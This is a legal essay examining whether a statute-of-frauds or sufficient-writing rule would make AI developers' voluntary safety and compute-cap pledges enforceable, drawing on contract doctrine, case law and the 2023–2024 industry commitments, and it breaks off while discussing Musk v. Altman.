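# Signed written commitments on AI compute and safety thresholds: what a statute of frauds rule would add to a public pledge

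## The statute of frauds and the pledges AI developers have made

A statute of frauds bars courts from enforcing certain kinds of contract unless the person who made the promise has signed a written record of it. The name comes from a 1677 act of the English Parliament, and nearly every American state has its own version. Contracts for the sale of land are the best-known example.

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test their models, guard them against theft and, in some cases, stop development if they cannot control the risks. These promises are mostly voluntary. The law could treat them as it treats land deals, and recognise a promise only when the developer has signed it and stated definite terms, including how much computing power it may use to train a model and which dangerous capabilities would oblige it to act. Nobody appears to have proposed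 exactly this rule, so any judgment about whether it would make the promises enforceable, or only more precise, has to rest on contract law, recent lawsuits, the AI statutes of 2025 and 2026, and the record of earlier pledges.

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Suppose Ann promises to sell Ben her field for £50,000, and Ben promises to pay. Ben is the promisee of Ann's promise, the person she made it to, and can normally sue if she breaks it. His promise to pay is the consideration, which is what the promisee gives or promises in exchange. English and American courts normally require consideration before a promise binds, however sincere it was. If Ann had merely announced at a village meeting that she would never build on the field, her neighbours could not normally sue her if she built on it.

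### What the 1677 act was for

The act was a response to lying witnesses. Its preamble, in British History Online's *An Act for prevention of Frauds and Perjuryes*, refers to "fraudulent Practices which are commonly endeavoured to be upheld by Perjury". Seventeenth-century courts had trouble catching the liars. Open Casebook's *More About Formalism*, a chapter of a contracts textbook, traces the problem to Slade's Case of 1602, after which a disappointed promisee could always take an informal bargain to a jury. Under the older procedure, a defendant could defeat a claim by swearing that he owed nothing and bringing others to swear that they believed him. The newer procedure favoured plaintiffs. Juries no longer consisted of neighbours who knew the facts, judges had few means of controlling verdicts, and the law barred the parties from testifying. A plaintiff could pay two men to swear that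 the defendant had sold him a field, and the defendant could not take the stand to deny it.

Section 4 of the act dealt with this by demanding a document. For five classes of agreement, nobody could sue unless the agreement, "or some Memorandum or Note thereof", was in writing and the defendant or an authorised agent had signed it. The five were:

- an executor's promise to pay damages out of his own estate
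- a guarantee of another person's debt
- an agreement made in consideration of marriage
- a contract for land or an interest in land
- an agreement "not to be performed within the space of one yeare"

Section 16 added sales of goods for £10 or more, though there part delivery or part payment would do instead of a document.

Nobody knows for certain why the statute covers these classes. In *Golden Ocean Group Ltd v Salgaocar Mining Industries PVT Ltd & Anor* (2012), the Court of Appeal noted that a law reform committee had concluded in 1953 that the field had been "arbitrarily chosen". Land is the easiest to explain. According to Open Casebook, the first three sections of the act dealt with transfers of land rather than contracts to sell it, and contemporaries may well have regarded those provisions as the most important. Until then an owner could create an interest in land by word of mouth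 or by a ceremony of handing over possession. The statute may have required writing because land was valuable and lasted longer than any witness's memory, and later buyers needed to know who owned it. This reason is an inference, but it fits a statute that cut most unwritten leases down to tenancies that either side could end at will.

Only the guarantee clause of section 4 remains in force in England and Wales, as the official text of the *Statute of Frauds* shows. A separate, stricter act of 1989 requires English land contracts to be made in writing, so a later note of an oral deal is not enough. Almost all American states copied the original classes of contract, and many added others. The one-year clause is still common there.

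Under the original act, an oral contract in one of the five classes was unenforceable but not void. Section 4 provides that "noe Action shall be brought", whereas sections 5, 7 and 9, on wills and trusts of land, make an unwritten disposition "utterly void and of none effect". In the example of Ann's field, suppose the 1677 rule or an American statute that follows it applies, and Ann and Ben shake hands on the sale but write nothing down. If Ann changes her mind, Ben cannot make her sell. But the contract exists, so if Ann later signs a letter recording the terms, Ben can sue on the original bargain, which he could not do if it had been void. And if both go through with the sale, Ann cannot demand the field back by arguing that there was never a contract.

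The document does not have to be elaborate. In *Golden Ocean*, brokers had negotiated a ten-year ship charter by email, and the guarantee behind a claim of about $54 million was a short phrase naming the company that "fully guaranteed" the charterer. The judges held that a series of emails could satisfy the act if the guarantor or its agent had signed them.

But the rule can defeat an honest claimant who has nothing in writing. Actionstrength, a subcontractor on a Yorkshire glass factory, won an award of around £1.3 million against the main contractor, which then became insolvent. Actionstrength sued the factory's owner on an oral guarantee, and the case reached the House of Lords in 2003. Estates Gazette's *Law lords dismiss Yorkshire development dispute* reports that the claim failed under section 4. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, accepted that Parliament had knowingly let some people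 break their promises. He thought that, in Parliament's view, there had been "too many cases in which the wrong side had been believed".

The statute of frauds gives defendants a defense against enforcement of some promises that would otherwise be enforceable. It does not make any promise enforceable. A signed letter from Ann helps Ben only because he already has a contract. Courts have made exceptions to the rule, and other writing requirements, such as the one for deeds, work quite differently.

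### Three kinds of AI pledge

The first major pledges came from Washington. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, which the Biden administration published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

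- have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
- reward outsiders for reporting flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society
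- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

No commitment limits the size of a model or names a danger level at which a company must stop.

The 2023 White House commitments appear in a government document with no signature block and no enforcement clause. Companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulation covers the same ground, and the introduction describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. An Associated Press story, carried as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

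Much of the wording is also loose. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", but didn't say how to measure power. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model for the companies that joined in September. The researchers found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had done enough, so to score the companies they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

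On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists most of the large American developers, along with Zhipu.ai of China and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

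Each company committed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to explain what it would do when a model reached one. The strongest clause is the nearest the industry has come to a joint promise to stop. In AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

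The pledge is still a list of names beneath a government announcement. Its text mentions "undersigned organisations", and a UK government press release described the companies as having signed, but the published version shows no signatures. The text labels the commitments voluntary and provides that the companies' approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

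The companies were to set out those thresholds in safety frameworks, the third kind of pledge. A safety framework is a developer's published document stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a burst of new and updated frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline set at Seoul. METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced models, counts twelve companies with a framework in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

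Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer writes its own framework, posts it on its own website and addresses it to no one in particular. The developer can also revise it, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's. California's Senate Bill 53 has partly changed the legal position by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

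All three kinds of pledge are already written and public. Some executives have made promises only in speeches or interviews, but the pledges that people cite and argue about are documents. There is therefore little risk of the problem Parliament faced in 1677, when hired witnesses swore to promises that were never made. The promise to set risk thresholds, for example, is on a government website. A rule that required only writing would disqualify very little. Requiring a signature would be stricter, since someone with authority would have to put the company's name to definite words.

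That might still be worth something, because the statute has defences besides preventing perjury. In 1937, when a majority of another law reform committee wanted to abolish what remained of section 4, a minority argued for keeping it for guarantees. They reasoned that a guarantor usually gets nothing out of the bargain, and that having to write the promise down would give him "an opportunity for thought" and ensure that the parties settled and recorded the terms. A developer's pledge is similarly one-sided. The contracts scholar Arthur Corbin thought the statute did more harm than good. He wrote that courts that insist on formalities "foster dishonest repudiation without preventing fraud". His objection has some force for AI too, since a developer that wanted to escape an awkward promise could point to the missing signature.

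### Obligation, precision and delegation

Better drafting and legal force are separate improvements, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second. A distinction from the study of international agreements helps to keep them apart. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, break the legal character of a commitment into three properties:

- **Obligation** is whether the commitment legally binds the party that made it.
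- **Precision** is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids.
- **Delegation** is whether third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes about it.

How binding a commitment is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party can each vary independently. A statutory cap on emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and quite precise but gave almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. American antitrust law is vaguely worded, but it binds because courts have the power to work out what it means.

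Abbott and colleagues had mainly states in mind. A company subject to national courts differs from a state because, once its promise is a contract, a court can interpret and enforce it without any further grant of authority. Obligation therefore involves a good deal of delegation, provided that somebody has the right to sue. The three properties don't measure compliance, and a company may keep or break a promise whatever its legal force.

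To see what a writing rule would do, it helps to have a single promise to test it on:

> Developer X will not train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP before 1 January 2029.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, and 10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros. The sample is a compute cap, a promise not to use more than a stated amount. A safety threshold is triggered by a capability or a level of risk rather than by the amount of compute. None of the eight White House commitments or the nine elements that METR finds in company frameworks is a compute cap.

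| Pledge | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Low: voluntary, pending regulation | Low: no test of fulfilment | None |
| Seoul commitments | Low: voluntary, despite the promise not to develop or deploy | Mixed: thresholds required, but each company sets its own | None: governments give input only |
| Safety frameworks | Low by themselves, higher where a statute requires compliance | Varies from broad descriptions to numerical benchmarks | Little, unless a statute supplies an enforcer |
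| Sample pledge | None from the words alone | High at first reading | None |

The sample pledge is far more exact than anything in the White House text, but it has no more legal force, because Developer X has named no promisee and received nothing in exchange. A notarized signature from its chief executive would not change either fact.

Suppose X had made the same promise to a particular investor in return for money. A promise made in December 2026 would run for just over two years, so in an American state whose statute of frauds has the one-year clause, the investor would probably need a signed writing to enforce it, even without a new law for AI.

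## Choose between a required writing and a sufficient writing

A legislature that wanted AI developers to put their commitments in a signed document could write either of two rules. Under a required writing rule, such as the statute of frauds, courts won't enforce a promise without the document, but the document alone doesn't make the promise binding. Under a sufficient writing rule, a promise in the right written form is binding even if nobody gave anything in return for it, as with an English deed. Both rules could call for the same document, but the first reduces the number of promises courts will enforce and the second increases it.

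### What a signature leaves undone

Suppose someone sues Developer X for training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. A court would work through roughly these questions:

1. Did X make the promise to this claimant?
2. Did the claimant give or promise something in exchange, or is there some other ground for enforcing the promise?
3. Does the statute of frauds cover this class of contract?
4. If it does, is there an adequate document that X or its agent signed?
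5. If there is no such document, does an exception apply?

A signature helps only with the fourth question. A pledge on a website addresses nobody in particular, and nobody has given anything in exchange for it. Under the basic American rules, which Davis (2017) sets out in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, a claim to enforce it would probably fail on the first two questions, before the judge needed to consider who signed what. A donor or investor has a better chance of counting as a promisee, which is how Elon Musk tried to present himself in Musk v. Altman, his suit over OpenAI's founding promises.

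The developer's intention to be legally bound is not enough either. Klass (2009) points out in *Intent to Contract* that an agreement also needs consideration to be a contract in both England and the United States. An intention not to be bound can matter more. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential 1981 summary of American law, such an intention may prevent a contract from forming if the promisor makes it plain. A company that labels its safety framework "voluntary" therefore gives a court a reason not to enforce it, even if its chief executive formally signs it.

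Adding AI commitments to the statute of frauds would therefore change only the answer to the third question, and only in the developer's favour. If X's chief executive told an investor by phone that, in return for $50 million, X would pause training until its safeguards were ready, existing law might well let the investor sue on that promise. Under the new rule, X could decline to sign anything and then use the lack of a signed writing as a defence.

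Companies do use the statute this way. *Reliance on Oral Promises* describes a dispute modelled on an American case, Olympic Holding Co. v. ACE Ltd., in which insurance companies negotiated a five-year joint venture and put its terms in writing. One company allegedly promised orally to sign, and its partner allegedly acted on that promise, but the company never signed. When the partner sued, the company cited the statute of frauds and asked the court to rule for it without a trial.

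### What counts as a signed memorandum

The standard for the document is fairly low. Section 131 of the Restatement, which the casebook chapter *Statute of Frauds* reprints with its official comments, requires a signed writing that:

- reasonably identifies the subject matter of the contract
- indicates that the parties have made a contract, or that the signer has offered one to the other party
- states with reasonable certainty the essential terms of the promises still to be performed

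Lawyers call this a memorandum, even if nobody intended it as one. A receipt or the minutes of a meeting can be enough, and so can an unsent letter to a friend if it records the bargain accurately. The signature can be any symbol that the signer makes or adopts to authenticate the document, including initials, a rubber stamp or a printed letterhead.

Several papers can also form one memorandum together. In September 1947 Nate Crabtree negotiated a two-year job as sales manager of the cosmetics firm Elizabeth Arden. A secretary noted the terms on a telephone order form, including the phrase "2 years to make good", but nobody signed it. The firm later prepared two payroll cards that gave his salary but not the length of the job. One manager initialled the first card and another signed the second. When the firm refused him a promised rise, Crabtree sued, and New York's highest court upheld an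 award of about $14,000. The court read the signed cards together with the unsigned form because all three plainly referred to the same deal.

Electronic documents have caused more trouble. Since 2000 a federal act has barred American courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic, but the claimant must still show that there was a signature. English judges accepted emails in the *Golden Ocean* guarantee case. *Text Messages Insufficient to Satisfy Statute of Frauds Mandate* (Eilender, Kissane and colleagues, 2022) describes a New York case over an oral agreement to sell two cemetery plots. The judge dismissed the claim because text messages did not meet the state's requirement that the seller "subscribe" the document. In California, *Section 1624* of the Civil Code (2019) provides that text messages and similar ephemeral messages cannot make a contract to convey land unless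 a written confirmation follows. A rule for AI commitments would avoid much litigation if it specified who must sign for the developer and how.

Would a safety framework on a company's website already pass? The nearest example in the Restatement is a newspaper advertisement in which a buyer offers to purchase goods on stated terms, with his name printed underneath. If a seller accepts, the advertisement is a sufficient memorandum against the buyer. A framework that a developer publishes under its own name looks similar, so the signature is probably not the obstacle. (A signature line that nobody filled in might be. In another of the Restatement's examples, a form with a printed letterhead and a blank space for signature does not count as signed.)

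The framework is more likely to fail because it doesn't indicate a contract. The buyer in the newspaper invited sellers to accept his offer, whereas a framework typically describes what the developer intends to do without inviting anyone to accept. Courts may also want to know who the other party is. *The Law Of Contracts*, an older treatise by Page, requires the memorandum to show "who is the promisee as well". The Restatement accepts a signed offer to the public that doesn't identify who will accept it, but there must still be an offer.

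A framework could be more useful as evidence of a separate contract. Suppose an investor provides money in instalments, and X agrees orally to follow its published framework for three years in return. If X's finance director then signs an email that refers to the framework, the two documents together might satisfy the statute. Under the Restatement, a signature does not ordinarily authenticate a document created after signing, so an email from January would usually cover the framework as it stood in January, and the investor should save a copy of that version. A version that X published in June would not count unless, for example, the agreement allowed X to update the terms.

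### How the one-year clause treats caps and pauses

The existing statute covers some AI commitments because of how long they last. Its one-year clause applies when a party cannot fully perform a promise within a year of making the contract. Courts have read the clause narrowly, and under the prevailing interpretation neither the actual nor the expected length of performance matters. In one of the Restatement's examples, a railway agrees to maintain a switch for as long as a lumber shipper needs it, and the shipper uses it for 15 years. The contract required no writing because the shipper's need might have ended within a year. A promise to sell five crops of potatoes from a farm in Minnesota does require one, because five crops cannot mature there in a year.

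As part of a contract made in December 2026, the sample pledge resembles the potato sale because X could not complete two years of restraint within one year.

It is safer to assume that the clause applies, though the investor might argue otherwise. The Restatement treats a shopkeeper's promise not to compete for five years as outside the clause, because if the shopkeeper died within the year, the buyer of the shop would have the equivalent of full performance. X might similarly dissolve in 2027 and never train another model. But its chips, staff and model weights would probably pass to somebody else who could carry on training, so the investor would not get the equivalent of what X had promised.

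Payment could change the result. Under the Restatement, once one side has fully performed, the one-year clause no longer prevents enforcement of the other side's promises. An investor who paid the whole sum at closing could then enforce an oral cap if she could prove it, but not if she still owed instalments. The Restatement would also require no writing if either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice, because it would treat the agreement's length as uncertain. A right to cancel held by only one side would not have that effect.

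A promise to "pause until safeguards are ready" is different because the safeguards might be ready within a year. The California Supreme Court considered an open-ended promise not to do something in *Hollywood M. P. Equipment Co. v. Furer* (Moore, 1940). An inventor had left wooden patterns for microphone parts with a machine shop, which agreed orally to make castings from them only when he ordered them. The shop allegedly made extra castings and sold them at prices below his. It argued that its promise had no time limit and so must last more than a year. The court rejected the argument because the inventor might have received all the castings he wanted within six months. It also relied on an earlier California case in which a creditor had promised not to foreclose until he obtained judgments against other people. That promise needed no writing because he might have obtained the judgments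 within a year.

A developer that promised "never" to train above the cap might be worse placed than one that promised a pause. The 1940 opinion distinguished a case in which neighbouring ranchers had agreed that no sheep would "ever" graze on certain land. That agreement fell within the clause because its wording clearly covered more than a year. California courts have kept to the narrow reading in other fields. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide to the state's employment law, warns employers that the statute does not defeat claims based on old oral promises of continued employment.

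So the present statute requires a writing for the dated cap but probably not for the pause, even though people are more likely to dispute the pause's terms. Courts may also refuse to enforce the pause if its end is too indefinite. A legislature that wanted all such commitments in writing would have to list them by subject rather than rely on their duration.

### Whether the statute shelters promise-breakers

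Corbin's complaint that formal requirements encourage dishonest repudiation has some force against a statute that would let a developer escape a promise it admits making. The Restatement's comments deny that the law has this purpose, finding no evidence that legislators meant to help people repudiate "firm oral agreements fairly made". Judges have acted on that view for more than three centuries, partly by being generous about what counts as a memorandum. In one example, a landowner writes to a buyer, sets out their oral bargain correctly and adds that he won't honour it because it was oral. His letter is a sufficient memorandum, so he is bound. An email from a developer's lawyers could bind the developer in the same way.

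Courts have two main exceptions for agreements with no document at all, and part performance is the older one. In *Beaver v. Brumlow*, a 2010 New Mexico case, the owners of a racehorse transport business agreed orally to sell an employee, Michael Brumlow, some land for a home. He and his wife spent about $85,000 on a mobile home, foundations, a septic system and other improvements, and she cashed in her retirement savings to help pay for them. The owners drove past daily and never objected, but changed their minds about the sale after Brumlow left to work for a competitor. The courts ordered them to sell the land at its appraised value of $10,000 because the couple had done so much in reliance on the agreement and with the owners' consent.

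The part performance exception would do little for AI commitments. Courts developed it for land contracts, and under the Restatement, part performance generally does not take a contract out of the one-year clause unless one side has performed in full. An investor who had paid half of what she owed for an oral compute cap could normally recover her money, but she could not stop the training run.

Section 139 of the Restatement contains a broader exception for reliance, closely related to promissory estoppel, under which courts can enforce a promise without consideration because someone foreseeably relied on it. Under section 139, a court may enforce a promise despite the statute of frauds if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court considers whether other remedies would be adequate, how substantial and reasonable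 the reliance was, and how well the claimant's conduct confirms that the promise existed. In one example, an airline pilot on leave let his right to return to his old job expire because a smaller airline had promised him two years' work. When the smaller airline dismissed him, he could recover damages even though he had no signed contract.

Crespi, a contracts scholar, compares three ways of handling such cases. Courts could hold that promises binding through reliance are not "contracts" and so fall outside the statute, accept any written evidence that the promise was made, or bar the defence where allowing it would be unjust. He prefers the last and thinks section 139 gives judges enough guidance to apply it.

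Even so, section 139 would be an uncertain basis for a safety commitment. According to its comments, reliance displaces the requirement of consideration more easily than the requirement of a writing. The court may also limit the remedy "as justice requires". A cloud company that built a data centre because X had orally promised to use particular safeguards might recover its costs but still be unable to make X adopt the safeguards. A member of the public who merely felt reassured by the promise has done nothing that a court could treat as reliance.

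Legislatures can also close these exceptions, as Parliament did for English land contracts in a 1989 act. The contract must be in writing, contain every term the parties have expressly agreed, and have both sides' signatures. If it omits one of those terms, there is normally no valid contract, an effect Lord Justice Rimer described in 2012 as "merciless". The act abolished part performance for these contracts, and in 2008 Lord Scott, in the House of Lords, rejected the use of estoppel to enforce an agreement that the act made void. The strictness suits land, where buyers usually have solicitors and later owners need certainty.

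The 1989 rule would help an AI developer that wanted to escape its commitment. X could search the negotiations for an agreed term that was left out of the final document, such as an allowance for failed training runs. A public pledge could not satisfy the rule, because there is no second party to sign it.

### Rules that make a writing enough

A deed is the oldest established way to bind oneself without getting anything in return. It once needed a wax seal, but by the twentieth century English courts accepted a red paper sticker or a printed circle containing the letters "L.S.", for *locus sigilli*, the place of the seal. Since the 1989 reforms, the document has had to make clear that it is a deed. An individual must sign it before a witness and then deliver it, which means showing an intention to be bound. A company can use two authorised signatories, or one director and a witness.

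If X executed the sample pledge as an English deed in favour of a named charity, the charity could sue even if it had paid nothing. The remedy might be disappointing, because English courts traditionally refuse to order performance for someone who gave nothing in return, and the charity would have trouble proving that a large training run had cost it money.

Many American states have abolished the special effect of the seal. Pennsylvania kept it and in 1927 also adopted the Uniform Written Obligations Act, which *What Should Be Done with the Common Seal in Pennsylvania* (1965) describes as a substitute for the seal. Under the act, which appears in the Pennsylvania Statutes as *When written instruments without consideration valid*, a signed written promise does not fail for lack of consideration if the signer also states in it, in any words, an intention to be legally bound. The drafters meant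 the act for every state, but Adams Drafting's *Don't State that the Parties Intend to Be Legally Bound* reports that only Pennsylvania has it and advises that those words generally serve no purpose elsewhere in the United States.

Pennsylvania's courts have limited the act. David Socko signed an agreement not to compete with his employer, Mid-Atlantic Systems, after he had started work there. The agreement stated that the parties intended to be legally bound, but the company gave him nothing new in return. Duane Morris's *"Intent to be Legally Bound" Insufficient Consideration for Non-Compete in Pennsylvania* (2015) reports that the state supreme court held the restriction void by four votes to one. Eakin (2015), dissenting in *Socko v. Mid-Atlantic Systems of CPA*, summarised the majority's view that the act provides a substitute for consideration but does not apply to a restrictive covenant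 in an employment agreement.

A compute cap is also a promise to limit one's business, so X might cite *Socko* against its own pledge. The comparison is weak because courts have long been suspicious of non-compete agreements on the ground that they can deprive a worker of a livelihood, and a large developer that promises to limit its own training doesn't face that risk. A legislature could remove the doubt by naming compute caps in the rule.

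California gives a signed writing partial effect. Under *§ 1614* of the California Civil Code, a written instrument is "presumptive evidence of a consideration", but this may achieve little. John and Doris Seyfert's company bought a liquor store for $170,000, mostly on credit, and the couple signed a personal guarantee shortly before the sale closed. After the company went bankrupt, a jury awarded the seller about $267,000 against them. The Seyferts said they had received nothing for the guarantee, and the trial judge told the jury that the couple had to prove this. Wiener (1990) reversed the judgment in *Rancho Santa Fe Pharmacy, Inc. v. Seyfert*, because the presumption only requires the signer to produce some evidence that there was no consideration. The claimant must then prove that there was. X could easily produce such evidence by showing that it published its pledge to the public without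 charging anyone.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and other business dealings that American states have enacted with variations, contains both a rule that requires a writing and a rule that makes one sufficient. Section 2-201, which Utah enacted as the Utah Code's *Formal requirements*, makes a sale of goods for $500 or more unenforceable without a signed writing, subject to exceptions. Under section 2-205, a merchant who offers in a signed writing to buy or sell goods, and gives an assurance that the offer will stay open, cannot withdraw it during the stated time, up to three months, merely because nobody paid for the assurance. Section 2-205 is a useful precedent for treating a company's signed assurance as binding in itself, but it covers offers to trade, not promises about how a company will run its business.

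In 1937, the English law reform committee recommended a much wider rule, under which a promise in writing would bind without consideration. A majority of the committee also wanted to abolish what remained of section 4. Together, the two changes would have largely replaced the required writing with a sufficient one. Parliament repealed most of section 4 in 1954 but never adopted the proposal on consideration.

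The table applies these rules to the sample pledge, which has no signature, no named promisee and no statement that X intends to be bound.

| Rule | What X would have to do | Effect on the sample pledge |
|---|---|---|
| One-year clause (Restatement and California) | Sign a memorandum with the essential terms | Removes a defence if X already has a contract, and otherwise does nothing |
| Guarantee clause still in force in England | Nothing | None, because X is not guaranteeing anyone's debt |
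| English land rule of 1989, if extended to AI | Put every agreed term in writing and have both sides sign | A public pledge fails for want of a second party, and a contract still needs consideration |
| California's presumption of consideration | Put the promise in a written instrument | Little, since X can easily show that nobody gave anything |
| Merchant's firm offer | Sign an offer to buy or sell goods and promise to keep it open | None, because X is not offering goods |
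| English deed | Execute and deliver the pledge as a deed | Binds X without consideration, if the deed identifies someone who can enforce it |
| Pennsylvania's act | Sign and state an intention to be legally bound | Lack of consideration no longer defeats the pledge, but someone must still have the right to sue |
| English proposal of 1937 | Put the promise in writing | Would have removed the need for consideration, but never became law |

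### What the form is good for

"Consideration and Form", a 1941 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, describes three functions of legal formality, which Open Casebook applies to the statute of frauds. The evidentiary function is to help prove what someone promised. The cautionary function is to make people think before they commit themselves, since writing and signing a document takes effort. The channelling function is to give people a recognised way to mark the promises they want courts to enforce, so that judges can tell those promises from others.

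The evidentiary function matters least for AI commitments, since the main pledges are already public documents. A signed and dated copy would still help when a developer has published several versions and people disagree about which one applied, and it would take little effort to produce. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn defended the statute in 1931 on the ground that large businesses already kept written records, so it disappointed fewer people. Keeping such records is more common among AI companies today than it was among manufacturers in the 1930s.

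Caution might improve the content of the promises. A communications team can publish a broad assurance about safety without asking whether the company could still keep it in two years. If a director had to sign a compute cap as a binding obligation, the company's engineers would probably check the number first. The promise might then be better, or it could just as easily be weaker, with a higher cap and more exceptions.

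The choice of rule matters most for channelling. Under a required writing rule, an unsigned promise is unenforceable, but a signed one may be unenforceable too. Regulators or customers who read a signed pledge would still have to ask about consideration and promisees. Under a rule like Pennsylvania's, they would learn much more from the statement of intent, and could recognise a pledge without one as a statement of policy.

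Klass argues that rules requiring people to state expressly whether they want legal liability can erode the informal trust that makes some relationships work. Marriage is the obvious example, and a research partnership between a developer and a university might be another. The harm seems smaller when a large company makes a public pledge to people it has never met. *Intent to Contract* also includes a new argument for the model act that Pennsylvania adopted.

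A developer that doesn't want to be bound can simply leave out the words, so a sufficient writing rule helps only if investors, customers or a government can persuade it to include them. But the rule takes nothing away from people who already have enforceable promises, provided that the legislature says so. A short version might read:

> A developer's signed promise about training compute or safety thresholds does not fail for lack of consideration if it names the persons who may enforce it and states that the developer intends to be legally bound. This rule does not affect any promise enforceable on other grounds.

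To use it, Developer X would have to rewrite the sample pledge to begin "Developer X, intending to be legally bound, promises" and then decide whom to name as the recipient of the promise.

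## Find a party who can enforce the promise

The sample pledge names nobody who may enforce it, so anyone who wants to sue Developer X needs her own legal basis for doing so. If she gave X something in exchange for the promise, she has consideration. If she only relied on the promise, she may have a claim in promissory estoppel. If X made the promise in a contract with somebody else, she may be a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties intended the contract to benefit.

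Suppose Ben buys Ann's field, and Ann promises him in the deal that his daughter may keep a pony on the land next door. The daughter can probably sue if Ann removes the pony, but a neighbour who enjoyed seeing it can't, because the contract benefited him only incidentally. California courts ask, among other things, whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract and whether letting her sue would fit the parties' reasonable expectations. An English act of 1999 lets the parties decide this themselves by stating in the contract that an outsider may enforce a term, as long as the contract identifies her by name, class or description.

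A claimant in an American federal court also needs standing, which broadly means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

### Who could sue on a safety pledge

The table shows how seven possible claimants would probably fare if X published a compute cap and then broke it.

| Claimant | Consideration | Reliance | Third-party beneficiary | Standing in federal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
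| Customer | For the service, but rarely for the pledge | Possible if the pledge persuaded her to buy | Only if another contract provides for it | Possible if she lost money |
| Investor who negotiates with X | Yes, if her contract includes the cap | Likely | Unnecessary | Usually |
| Buyer of shares on an exchange | None, because her money goes to the seller | Hard to prove | Unlikely | Possible if the breach lowered the share price |
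| Donor | Possible if she attached conditions to the gift | Possible | Unnecessary | Possible if the gift had a specific purpose |
| Employee | Work, but in exchange for pay | Possible if she gave up another job | Unlikely | Possible if she lost income |
| Rival developer | None without an agreement | Possible if it held back its own training | Unlikely | Possible if it lost sales |
| Member of the public | None | Rarely more than reassurance | Only if a contract provides for it | Weak before any harm occurs |

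An investor who negotiates directly with X is in the best position, because she can withhold her money until X puts the cap in the contract. Someone who buys X's shares on a stock exchange has no such leverage. Securities law may help that buyer if X misled the market about its safety practices, but the claim depends on a false statement rather than a broken promise. If X meant what it published and changed its mind a year later, the buyer may have no claim.

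A customer also pays X, but for what the service contract describes. Standard software terms often state that the document is the whole agreement, which makes it hard to rely on a promise made elsewhere on the developer's website. A bank or a government department might be large enough to insist on adding the safety framework to its contract. An ordinary subscriber could try consumer-protection law if false safety statements persuaded her to buy, though she would probably recover little more than the price of her subscription.

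American courts have sometimes treated policies in a staff handbook as part of an employee's contract, and a researcher at X might argue that the safety framework is such a policy. But the handbook cases mostly concern the employee's own job security or benefits, while a compute cap protects other people. She would have a stronger claim if X's recruiter had used the cap to persuade her to leave another job. Even then, a court would be more likely to compensate her for lost pay than to stop a training run.

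A rival that slowed its own training because X had promised to do the same might lose more than anyone else if X broke its promise. But X would argue that no sensible competitor stakes its business on a pledge that X can revise. If the rival had agreed to slow down in exchange for X's promise, it would have given consideration, but the agreement might breach competition law.

The public has the most at stake, but it might not be able to enforce even a binding contract between an AI developer and a government. In H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co., a 1928 New York case, a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. When a warehouse burned down, the owner sued the company for failing to provide enough water. The court dismissed the claim because it found no intention to make the company liable to individual residents. A court would probably treat a developer's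 contract with a government department the same way unless the contract gave outsiders a right to sue.

### Musk v. Altman

Courts have tested the donor's position most fully, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed in emails that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. Musk gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent.

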